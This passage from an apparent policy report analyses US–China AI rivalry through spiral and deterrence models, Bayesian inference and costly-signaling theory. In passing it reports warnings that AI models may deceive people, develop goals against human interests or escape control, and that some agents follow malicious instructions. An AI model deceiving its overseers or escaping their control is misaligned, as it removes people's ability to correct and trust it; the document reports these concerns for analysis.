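A spiral can happen without anyone making a mistake. Stephen Van Evera's course note *Three Types of Spirals* separates spirals by cause. In a tragedy, a state knows that its measures threaten others and expects a hostile reply, but it has no other way to protect itself. The other two types are blunders. In one, a state threatens others on purpose, believing they will give in, and when they resist, it decides that its threats were too mild. Van Evera puts Kaiser Wilhelm II in this group. In the other, a state injures a rival's interests without knowing it, as the Americans did at the Yalu.

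A government can avoid blunders by studying its rival's interests and its own past conduct more honestly. This does not help in a tragedy, because both sides already understand what is happening.

Van Evera would reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that arise from misperception. Andrew Kydd uses it more broadly in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), which analyzes an arms race between states that are unsure of each other's motives but reason without bias. In his model, escalation still makes the other side reasonably more afraid, because greedy states escalate too. Kydd also asks when a security seeker can safely hold back to reassure its rival.

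### What a buildup proves

The rational and psychological versions are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is greedy, and believes that greedy states build up their forces with probability 0.9. If security seekers build with probability b, then after seeing a buildup the government should put the chance of greed at

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × b) = 0.9 / (0.9 + b)

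If the government thinks that security seekers are usually frightened and build with probability 0.8, the buildup raises its estimate only from 50 percent to about 53 percent. If it thinks they build with probability 0.2, its estimate rises to about 82 percent. The table also gives the results for a second buildup and for restraint.

| What the government sees | Estimate if b is 0.8 | Estimate if b is 0.2 |
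|---|---|---|
| One buildup | 53% | 82% |
| Two buildups | 56% | 95% |
| No buildup | 33% | 11% |

(The figures for two buildups treat each as separate evidence. If a state that starts building usually carries on, the second buildup should change the estimate less.)

In the psychological version, a government puts the probability that a security-seeking neighbor would build at 0.2 when it is really 0.8, because it can't imagine that it frightens anyone. Acheson reasoned this way about both NATO and the Yalu. Suppose two security seekers both make this mistake, and one of them builds. The other becomes 82 percent sure that the first is greedy and builds in reply, which makes the first equally sure about the other. After one more round, each is 95 percent sure that the other is greedy, though neither is. If both had used 0.8, they would have been only 56 percent sure by then.

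But 0.2 can also be correct. Suppose that frightened security seekers build with probability 0.8, while those that feel safe build with probability 0.1. If one security seeker in seven is frightened, the average is 0.2, and a government that knows this is right to raise its estimate to 82 percent. It will badly misjudge the one in seven that is frightened, even though its reasoning is sound. So two governments that agree about a rival's weapons can reach very different conclusions because they disagree about whether the rival is afraid.

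Data centers are weaker evidence of a state's motives than missiles, since companies build them to serve customers whatever their government wants. If data centers are built in greedy states with probability 0.95 and in security-seeking states with probability 0.9, seeing them raises the estimated probability that a state is greedy from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

When frightened states usually build, restraint is more informative than arming. The left-hand column moves 3 points after a buildup and 17 points in the opposite direction without one. Governments tend to overlook restraint because it is often less dramatic than new weapons and crises. Jervis notes that American statesmen drew few inferences from Moscow's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, which ended the Soviet occupation of eastern Austria. The Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War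 also made little impression.

### The price of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose that firmness toward a frightened rival does a state 20 units of harm, through wasted arms and added danger, that conciliating a greedy rival does 10, and that the right policy toward either does none. Firmness is then better only if the chance that the rival is greedy is above 20/(20 + 10), or 67 percent. A government that puts this chance at 53 percent should conciliate, and one that puts it at 82 percent should stand firm, though both saw the same buildup. If the two harms were swapped, the threshold would fall to 33 percent and both governments should stand firm.

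Jervis wanted states to look for policies that would not fail disastrously if they had misjudged the rival. Such a policy would combine a clear willingness to fight with reassurance and serious attention to the other side's interests. Suppose it would cost 4 whichever kind of rival the state faced. The expected costs would be:

| Chance that the rival is greedy | Firm policy | Conciliatory policy | Combined policy |
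|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 9.4 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 82% | 3.6 | 8.2 | 4 |

The combined policy is best for one government and nearly best for the other, but the figure of 4 assumes that a state can be firm without frightening a nervous rival and reassuring without tempting a greedy one. Jervis admitted that this was difficult and that neither officials nor scholars had fully worked out how to do it.

### A rival that is both greedy and afraid

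A combined policy can be right even when a government has no doubt about its rival's motives. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) points out that Jervis's models leave out states that are both greedy and insecure, such as one that wants a neighbor's land but also fears losing its own.

| | Feels secure | Feels insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Security seeker** | Has little reason to arm or expand | The spiral model's rival: offensive forces frighten it |
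| **Greedy** | The deterrence model's rival: concessions look like weakness | Both dangers at once |

A firm policy damages relations when it makes an insecure rival less safe. Glaser notes that insecure states compromise less, are more confrontational in crises and have more reason to start a preventive war. A soft policy does damage when a greedy rival sees it as a lack of resolve. A rival that is both greedy and insecure can react badly to either policy.

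The natural remedy is to be firm about defense while avoiding forces that threaten the rival's survival. Glaser observes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the main features of a cooperative policy even if a state adopts it alone. He doesn't rule out all offensive forces, since some don't make the rival less secure. The remedy also depends on whether defensive measures can be distinguished from offensive ones. A state can be firm without threatening its rival by stationing troops behind fixed forts, but it can't defend its networks by breaking into the rival's without posing a threat.

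Glaser distinguishes the deterrence model from deterrence theory in general, which rests on fewer assumptions. In the deterrence model, a state's rival is very greedy, the two have few common interests, and the rival knows that the state is not greedy. The rival also takes concessions for weakness, and backing down on one issue damages the state's credibility on all the others. Someone can drop several of these assumptions and still think that threats of retaliation prevent attacks. For instance, a threat may both deter and frighten a rival that doubts the state is peaceful.

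In Glaser's view, a state's policy may also help one faction in a rival state win power from another without changing any official's opinions. He cites the political scientist Jack Snyder's suggestion that arms-control talks could help civilians gain influence over Soviet defense policy. Glaser thinks armed forces generally favor offensive policies, so a larger civilian role might make a government less threatening even if its goals stayed the same.

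### Was the Cold War a spiral?

In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis says he gave different answers over the years to whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. His 2001 article lists what we should find if it was one. Both governments would have cared mainly about defending themselves, regretted the conflict and looked for ways to calm it. They would have passed up chances to expand unless they thought their safety required it. Fear of being cheated would have been a bigger obstacle to agreements than the disagreements themselves.

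He finds that the United States partly fits this description. It already had most of what it wanted and would gladly have kept the world as it was. But American leaders didn't believe the world would stay that way, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could, which in practice looked much like expansion.

The Soviet Union fits the spiral model less well. Stalin put pressure on Iran and Turkey, and he approved North Korea's invasion of the South because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. He held back mainly where he expected strong Western opposition, as the deterrence model would predict. He also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, so it is hard to see what would have reassured him. His successors had more hope of lasting peace, but they believed that Communism was bound to spread and that they had a duty to help it. At the 1961 Vienna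 summit, Khrushchev gave Kennedy little reassurance when he said that the Soviet Union would not impose its system on anyone but that Communism would triumph anyway.

Jervis concludes that the root of the Cold War was, at best, a clash of social systems. He calls a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but technology, events beyond their control or their own high demands make safety impossible. Conciliating a state that nothing reasonable can reassure is as futile and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, even though the state's motives are defensive. Neither of his 1976 models covers such a rival, because in the spiral model reassurance reduces fear, and in the deterrence model the rival isn't afraid.

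Jervis still thinks that parts of the Cold War fit the spiral model. By the mid-1960s each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and afterward both governments kept arming out of fear of inferiority, with little hope of gain. The Soviet army in Europe is another example. Moscow needed many troops to control its satellites, but it kept more than it needed for that and prepared them to attack. Western leaders had to assume the worst, and the United States built larger and more varied nuclear forces, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. He found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked attack on Western Europe after 1950.

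His overall conclusion depends on how Moscow would have responded to more generous American offers. The Soviet documents available to him in 2001 contained no sign that it would have reciprocated, but he acknowledged that even complete records might not settle the question.

### What would tell the models apart

Growing hostility is not enough to show that a spiral caused a conflict. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly harsh measures through the 1930s, ending with the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis thinks that these exchanges mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan was willing to risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States was willing to fight to prevent that.

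An arms race doesn't show which model applies. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models the deterrence side of the argument, and in it two states race because they have a real conflict of interest and are unsure whether one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. Neither state misjudges the other's motives, so reassurance would not end the race.

The two models make opposite predictions about how a rival responds to concessions and to firmness. The spiral model assumes the rival is frightened, so a concession should lead it to relax and perhaps make one of its own, while firmness should make it more hostile. The deterrence model assumes the rival is greedy, so it should retreat when a state stands firm and ask for more when offered a concession. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American journalist that Moscow would meet Western concessions with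 further demands.

A government's responses to concessions and threats are useful evidence of its motives, but they can mislead. A frightened government may ignore a concession because it suspects a trick, and a greedy one may reciprocate for a while because it expects to be stronger later. A frightened government may also back down from a threat because it is weak, and remember the humiliation.

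A rival's unused opportunities are harder to explain away. A greedy state should take what it can easily get, whereas a security seeker should often leave it alone. Stalin passed up some chances, most obviously in Greece, but Jervis thinks he usually held back because he expected resistance. Restraint is therefore better evidence of security seeking when nobody would have stopped the state.

The kind of weapons a rival buys can also indicate its motives. Glaser distinguishes offensive forces that a state needs for its defense, which reveal little about its motives, from those it could do without, which suggest greed. But a state may also buy unnecessary forces to trade away in arms-control talks or because of domestic politics. By Glaser's distinction, the Soviet army in Europe would have suggested greed, since it was larger and more offensive than Moscow needed. Yet on Jervis's account,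 Soviet leaders kept it that way because few civilians knew much about it and Brezhnev did not want to challenge the generals.

Even a complete record of a leader's reasons may not settle whether he was greedy, because the answer can depend on how far back the historian traces his motives. According to recent scholarship that Jervis cites, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to strengthen his position against the Western powers in Berlin, which makes the act look offensive. But he probably wanted to press them over Berlin to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which makes it look defensive.

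A government's private papers are still the best evidence of its motives, but its rivals almost never have them. In the 1870s Disraeli's government greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions in the Balkans and the Near East. The historian Robert Seton-Watson thought that the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the cabinet member most hostile to Russia. But if the czar had known that the British were reading his telegrams, he could have written them to deceive, so the British would have had no reason to believe them. Stolen papers are more convincing, and Jervis suggests that Soviet spies with good access to American thinking may have helped both countries if they persuaded Moscow that American motives were defensive.

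## What the evidence says about American and Chinese intentions

Nobody outside Beijing has published what Xi Jinping tells his advisers about AI, and American officials keep most of their deliberations secret, so outsiders have to judge both governments by their plans, statements and conduct. They can ask how each government responds to concessions and to firmness, what it refrains from doing when nobody would stop it, and whether it would still want an advantage if it felt safe.

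### Is China racing, and toward what?

In a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the assumption of many American officials and executives that Beijing wants to reach superintelligence first. As quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

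Rendall and colleagues mostly agree. They see little public sign, in what China says or does, that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and profit from policies meant to beat China. The US Air Force was in a similar position when it overestimated Soviet missiles. The companies' claims could still be true, so it helps to look at what Beijing has planned and funded.

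Chinese plans focus mostly on using AI. Under AI Plus, Beijing wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The current five-year plan keeps AI Plus as a priority and lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy, according to Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Di Dongsheng writes in *China's AI Strategy* that Americans pursue AI like a quest for divine enlightenment while fearing that China will get there first, and that China prefers specialized systems that earn money.

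China's visible budgets don't look like a crash program either. In March 2025 Beijing announced a venture fund that would invest about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) in AI and several other technologies over 20 years. That is roughly $7 billion a year, while the largest American technology companies spend hundreds of billions. The fund is a small part of Chinese spending, since local governments and companies like Alibaba invest much more. China's share of the world's AI compute, about 10 percent, is poor evidence of restraint, because American controls keep Chinese companies from buying as many chips as they want.

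### What changed in 2026

Some of the evidence that China is not racing weakened during the year. In July Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models, one of the controls that Rendall and colleagues had found missing. In September a top official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Researchers in Chinese laboratories told Mint that they trail the Americans by months or more, and the people who build and regulate Chinese models do not intend to slow down while the Americans pull further ahead.

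Chinese companies have also become more ambitious in public. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the developer Zhipu (called Z.ai in earlier sections) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies now expect AI to match people at most mental work but don't yet take superintelligence seriously. Companies in both China and California also make such promises to impress investors.

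Chinese warnings about AI grew stronger over the same period. China's internet regulator has listed the loss of human control as a future risk since 2024, according to NDTV's *Explained*, and in 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers think it gives only the journal's own view.

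Chinese scientists had said similar things earlier. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has a reason to collect encouraging quotations. The warnings also support two opposite readings. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion may want to prevent one, but it may also want to get there first, which it would have no reason to do if it dismissed the idea.

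So the answer depends on what "racing" means.

| What Beijing or Chinese companies might be racing toward | Public evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using AI throughout the economy | Strong: official targets and the five-year plan |
| Matching the best American models | Strong: statements by officials and engineers |
| AI that improves itself | Some: the stated aims of a few companies |
| Superintelligence, as a state project to dominate rivals | None widely known |

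An empty last row is strong evidence against a secret state project only if such a project would probably have left traces. Suppose an analyst begins with a 30 percent chance that one exists. If outsiders had a 90 percent chance of noticing it, their failure to notice one lowers the estimate to 4 percent. If they had only a 20 percent chance, the estimate falls to 26 percent. A project that relied on enormous data centers would probably show up in satellite pictures, but one that relied on better algorithms or stolen model weights might not.

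Other analysts infer intentions from what each country could gain. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, meaning that only the winner gets anything. If leaders in Beijing agree, they have a reason to race whatever they say in public. But Späth also finds that open models regularly close the gap to the frontier within months, which is hard to reconcile with only the winner benefiting. His argument also doesn't show what either government believes, only what each could gain.

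### What Washington says it wants

The United States is much more open than China about wanting to lead. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In September 2026 he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that in the same month House Speaker Mike Johnson said rushing safety rules into law would make the country lose the race to China, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

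Talk of dominance doesn't prove that a government is greedy, since Mearsheimer would expect a frightened great power to seek dominance too. But this would hardly reassure a Chinese official, because if Washington seeks dominance out of fear, Beijing can satisfy it only by staying behind.

US conduct has been less consistent than US slogans. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington isn't always racing. In November 2026, after they wrote, the Commerce Department restricted foreign data centers that rent to Chinese companies, which suggests the opposite. In its 2026 defense strategy, the Pentagon says that a "decent peace" China could accept is possible. Analysts in Beijing can therefore find official support for conflicting views of American aims.

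Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a lead in order to slow down, which is why his argument for one deserves the most attention. In September 2026 he called on the industry to pace AI development so that safety work could keep up. He also argued that the United States and its partners should keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", to gain time. A leader that is twelve months ahead can spend up to twelve months on safety before a rival overtakes it, compared with three months if its lead is only three. In his view, tighter chip controls therefore give the leader more time to be cautious.

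Amodei's argument assumes the deterrence model, at least for China. It assumes that Beijing would use an American slowdown to get ahead, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and that the controls won't make China speed up and erase the extra time they were meant to provide. He once put more weight on the danger of the race itself. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at an advisory firm, recalls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". China was much further from the frontier then, which may explain the change.

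### How this reads in Beijing

Amodei's phrase about the lead nearly repeated one that Jake Sullivan used in 2022 as national security adviser. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that two administrations and a leading company shared one settled plan. China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. Leia Wang, a Carnegie scholar, told CBS News that Beijing sees the idea of slowing down as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

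Under Amodei's proposal, the United States would slow down by choice, China would slow down because it lacked chips, and the gap between them would remain. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American official, says China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. As long as its leaders believe that, they have reason to refuse any limit that freezes the gap, whether they fear the United States or want to overtake it.

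*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how American officials stopped treating AI as a general-purpose technology and began to treat it as the core of national competition. Xiao again argues that China sees American policy as containment. She also writes that Western officials expect rules and openness to build trust over time, whereas Chinese officials tend to want trust before they cooperate on sensitive technology. If she is right, an American who takes a Chinese refusal of inspections as proof of bad faith may be misreading ordinary caution.

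Liu Chong directs a center for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. In September 2026, just after Trump and Xi met in Washington, he proposed that the two countries first agree on a common language for AI risks, even if their competition gets worse. 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, summarizes his questions for a Korean news site: how much independent behavior makes an AI dangerous, which acts of a model count as security incidents, and when a developer should slow or stop training.

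Liu doesn't believe in fixed red lines because the technology changes too quickly. He would instead adjust the response as the risk grows. He thinks American companies should go first in disclosing risks, since most of the best American models are closed and outsiders can't examine them. A state would ask for such information whether it was frightened and trying to judge a danger or greedy and trying to catch up. But Liu says neither country needs to share core technology or model parameters, and a state that only wanted to copy American work would have little use for the remaining information.

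His article can't be taken as a record of private deliberations, since CICIR publishes for foreign readers as well as Chinese ones and the two governments had scheduled their next talks on AI for November. But it is consistent with what the institute wrote before the summit. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a CICIR essay in May called for "constructive strategic stability" in AI and cited the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by scientists outside China.

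Beijing's response to one American concession offers a rough test of the two models. In July 2025 the Trump administration lifted its three-month-old ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Within weeks, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials were discouraging companies from buying it. The deterrence model predicts that a greedy rival would take the chips and demand better ones. Beijing behaved more like a government that suspected a trick, and Lutnick's remark gave it some reason to. But Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei's chips, and that alone could explain its response.

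### The case for deterrence

Remler argues that the main danger of Chinese AI comes from the political system that builds it. The Communist Party defines its core interests as sovereignty, security and development, which he says it treats as nonnegotiable and unlimited in scope. To control Taiwan, it needs forces that can deter or defeat an American intervention. To protect its rule, it has to keep foreigners from undermining its legitimacy, which Remler thinks it can't do within a US-led international order. If he is right, reassurance can't achieve much.

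Yet much of what he describes is fear. Xi wants technological self-reliance partly to protect China from American pressure. In 2023 Chinese military commentators argued that Western AI systems could subtly push users toward Western political values. In September 2026 the minister of state security listed threats to Party rule among the risks of AI, according to Mint. Washington could hardly calm these fears without asking American companies to censor their models for Beijing. This comes close to what Jervis called a "deep" security dilemma.

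Remler also describes weaknesses in Chinese models that can do harm even when nobody in Beijing does anything. The models are cheap or free and have spread around the world, and according to a figure he cites, agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than American ones. Neither threats nor reassurance would fix these weaknesses. His six recommendations mostly concern testing and sharing information, such as publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Beijing would dislike these measures, but they wouldn't make China much less safe. A reader can therefore accept Remler's dark view of the Party and still recommend measures that are unlikely to feed a spiral.

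Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a much harsher view of China's intentions in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute that works mainly on nuclear strategy. They call Beijing's intentions "revisionist", meaning that it wants to overturn the existing world order. They argue that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies comply, and because it gains whenever the leader slows down. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny the technology to China as broadly as it can.

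Dodge and Hochberg's evidence that Beijing would cheat is mostly historical: Chinese conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet record on arms control. These are good reasons to want verification, but weak evidence of what Chinese leaders plan for AI. Their second reason, that slowing the leader helps China, implies that Beijing should have welcomed the September calls for a slowdown, especially if it meant to cheat, but Beijing rejected them. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that nobody had offered a treaty, and that Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead.

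A deeper problem with their argument is that they treat Chinese offers to cooperate as an attempt to weaken the United States, and would presumably treat a refusal as hostile too. Acheson reasoned the same way about Soviet objections to NATO. A government that judges its rival like this will never discover that it was wrong about the rival's intentions.

Taiwan is the best evidence for the deterrence model. Beijing has refused to renounce the use of force against the island, and a guarantee that nobody would attack China wouldn't end its claim. Chinese officials would say they only want to keep what already belongs to them, but Taiwan governs itself, so taking it would be expansion at the expense of the people who live there. This doesn't show that Beijing wants AI in order to dominate the rest of the world, but it does mean that the United States and China would have a serious conflict of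 interest, in which AI would matter, even if they understood each other perfectly.

### Advantage as well as safety

Some Chinese analysts say their own country wants more than safety. Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that the competition is "not simply a 'security dilemma'". He thinks that neither side trusts the other and both are afraid of falling behind. But he also thinks the effects could be worse than those of an ordinary security dilemma, because both governments want to use the technology to change things in their favor. He warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

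Di's judgment of China carries some weight because it contradicts the official line that China does not seek an AI arms race. An American analyst who said the same of Washington would be repeating the government's own slogans. Di is even more open about commercial ambitions. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, and compares this with Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside.

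Wanting an advantage isn't always greed in the sense that matters here. Selling more software isn't conquest, and a pure security seeker would also want better air defenses, even though they shift the balance in its favor. Qi's most worrying example concerns nuclear forces. If AI let the stronger side find the other's missiles, he writes, the stronger side would be both able and tempted to deprive the other of the ability to retaliate. The weaker side might then feel that it had to use its weapons or lose them. A government tempted in this way may have started out seeking only security.

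Even a mild desire for advantage can make a government much more likely to build out of fear. In the stag hunt of the first section, a government held back if it was more than 67 percent confident that its rival would too. Suppose the pleasure of being ahead raises the value of building alone from 3 to 3.8. Both governments still prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 4, to any other outcome, but the confidence each needs to hold back rises to about 91 percent. A government that is 80 percent confident would have held back before but will now build.

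In Qi's view, reassurance would help but would not end the competition. The two governments may still find it easier to work together to prevent accidents, because neither gains if an AI system escapes its control or starts a war by mistake. Qi thinks this shared danger makes limited cooperation possible, but he doubts that recognizing it will be enough to stop each side from reacting to the other's moves.

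Public evidence can't show how far either government's ambitions would shrink if it felt safe. Washington has never offered Beijing equality in AI, so nobody knows whether China would settle for it, and China has never led in frontier AI, so nobody has seen how it would use a lead. The United States does lead, and outsiders can watch how it uses that position. So far it has sold China some chips and withheld others, and shared its best hacking model with banks and governments in friendly countries but not with China. These choices might have come from either fear or greed.

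## Reassurance through costly signals

Admiral Tirpitz's assurance that Germany would have only thirteen dreadnoughts did not calm Britain in 1909. It was true, but Germany would have said the same if it had secretly planned seventeen.

Any state can say that it is peaceful, and a greedy state may gain more than a peaceful one from being believed. Game theorists call statements that a state can make without giving anything up "cheap talk". Governments have already made such statements about AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions the November 2024 agreement in which Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should control nuclear weapons, and a declaration on responsible military AI that sixty countries have endorsed. These may help governments form shared habits, but a government that planned to ignore them had no reason not to join.

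In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, Patell and Guest still see some use in diplomacy. Officials who name the same goals year after year reveal something about their priorities. Regular talks also help a government find out whether its rival believes its assurances. Without them, it might learn this only when the rival attacks.

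### What a greedy state would refuse to pay

Only some actions are more convincing than words. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones will take greater risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A costly signal has to be harder on a greedy state than on a security seeker, by enough that only the security seeker finds it worth sending.

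Suppose a security seeker would gain 6 from being trusted, because it could then spend less on arms. A greedy state would gain 10 from deceiving a rival into lowering its guard. Here is each state's net gain from each of three signals.

| Signal | Security seeker | Greedy state | Who would send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 5 | 1 | 5 | Both |
| Spend 8 | −2 | 2 | Only the greedy state |
| Give up a weapon worth 2 to a security seeker and 12 to a greedy state | 4 | −2 | Only the security seeker |

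No flat cost can reassure the rival, because a greedy state would accept any cost that a security seeker would. The security seeker would accept a cost of up to 6, and the greedy state up to 10. Giving up the weapon does reassure the rival, because a greedy state needs it for conquest while a security seeker loses little without it.

Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal is convincing because of what it would cost a dishonest sender, not because of what the security seeker sacrifices. A signal that cost a security seeker nothing and a greedy state a great deal would be better than one that was costly for both. States that want to look tough have many such signals, since a public threat costs little to a government that really would fight. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder because the best-known ways of reassuring a rival also leave an honest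 state more exposed.

The example also assumes that offensive and defensive capabilities can be told apart. Suppose the state had to give up secret access to a rival's computer networks instead of a weapon. That access would help it attack, but it also gives warning of the rival's attacks, so a security seeker might lose 8 by giving it up. Since trust is worth only 6, the security seeker would keep the access, just as a greedy state would.

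### How large the first step should be

In a later version of Kydd's theory, two states meet twice, first over something small and then over something that matters more. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested it with people in a laboratory. In its version, a security seeker gets 2 if both sides cooperate and 1 if it cheats a cooperating rival, while a greedy state gets the reverse. Either type loses 1 if it cooperates and the rival cheats, and gets 0 if neither cooperates.

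Let t be the probability each side gives to the other being a security seeker, and let α be the size of the first meeting's stakes compared with the second's. If t is below one half, solving the game with these payoffs shows that the first meeting separates the two kinds of state when α lies between

2t and 2t/(1 − 2t)

Below that range, a greedy state will cooperate at first so that it can gain more by cheating later, and above it even a security seeker is too afraid to cooperate.

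| Chance that the rival is a security seeker | Smallest useful first step | Largest step a security seeker would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% of the final stakes | 150% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 11% |

Kydd's main argument against the pessimists is that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. But the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. A government that sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is peaceful must choose a step worth between 20 and 25 percent of the final stakes, and nobody can measure the stakes of an AI race that precisely. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem" and trace it to Evan Montgomery and to Rosato, who doubt that the conditions for a convincing signal often exist.

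The experiment gave some support to both sides. Peaceful players recognized each other best when the first stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But the effect was much smaller than his theory implies, and pairs of peaceful players often competed anyway. Low initial trust also made cooperation considerably harder, although in his theory a smaller first step should make up for it. Governments have more time and expert advice than laboratory players, but also much more to lose.

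### The danger of going first

*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery 2006) argues that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it is peaceful. Montgomery thinks this is no easier in Jervis's safest world, where defense has the advantage and can be distinguished from offense. Greedy states also buy defensive forces there, so buying them proves little, and a state has to make large concessions to reveal its motives. A state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offense and defense are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

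Reassurance is often riskiest where states need it most. When offense has the advantage, a frightened state has the most to gain from calming its rival, but it could lose everything if it gives up arms and has misjudged the rival.

Two of Montgomery's cases show how much the kind of concession matters. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million men in the Soviet armed forces, but said nuclear missiles made up for the lost strength. A greedy Soviet Union could have done the same. In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with river-crossing units that would have been especially useful in an invasion. Giving up these forces would have been a much greater sacrifice for an aggressor.

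AI does badly on Montgomery's test because the same model can often find flaws for an attacker or a defender. Yoder adds another obstacle: a rising state has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behavior today is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

A rival may also not know which issue an action concerns. When Beijing extended its pause on the minerals ban in November 2026, it could have been showing goodwill over technology, protecting its trade or preparing for a summit. American sales of H200 chips are just as ambiguous, because Nvidia wanted the money. A greedy state can exploit this by linking its concessions to whatever its rival cares about most and attributing its hostile acts to a minor issue.

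### Promises from a state that expects to win

Patell and Guest examine the hardest case of a rising state, in which the United States may soon use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other governments might attack first if they expect the United States to end their independence, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". The United States could reduce this danger by committing beforehand not to trample anyone, a policy they call restraint.

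They sort the available signals with a scheme from Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

| | Cost is the same whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost, such as mobilizing troops | Reducible cost, such as a deposit the state gets back if it keeps its word |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost, such as maintaining a foreign base | Tied hands, such as disgrace for breaking a public promise |

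Their appendices model these costs as a game. The American government is either restrained or greedy, and its rival doesn't know which. The rival can start a war now, or wait until the United States has its advantage and hope the government is restrained. Suppose war would cost each side 5, and trampling the rival would be worth 10 to a greedy government and nothing to a restrained one.

A restrained government would accept sunk costs of up to 5 to avoid the war. A greedy one would accept up to 15, because it would avoid the same war and collect the prize as well, so it would match any amount the restrained government was willing to sink. Installment costs fail to separate the two for the same reason. Neither kind of cost gives a greedy government a reason to behave better once it has its advantage.

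Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they depend on what the government does later. If trampling the rival brought a penalty of 12, a greedy government would lose 2 by doing it and so would hold back. The rival still wouldn't know which kind of government it faced, but it wouldn't need to. This is quite different from Kydd's signal, which reveals what a state wants. In the basic game, neither tied hands nor a deposit does that. (They can reveal a greedy government only if it would rather fight at once than leave a decisive advantage unused.)

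#### When the prize grows

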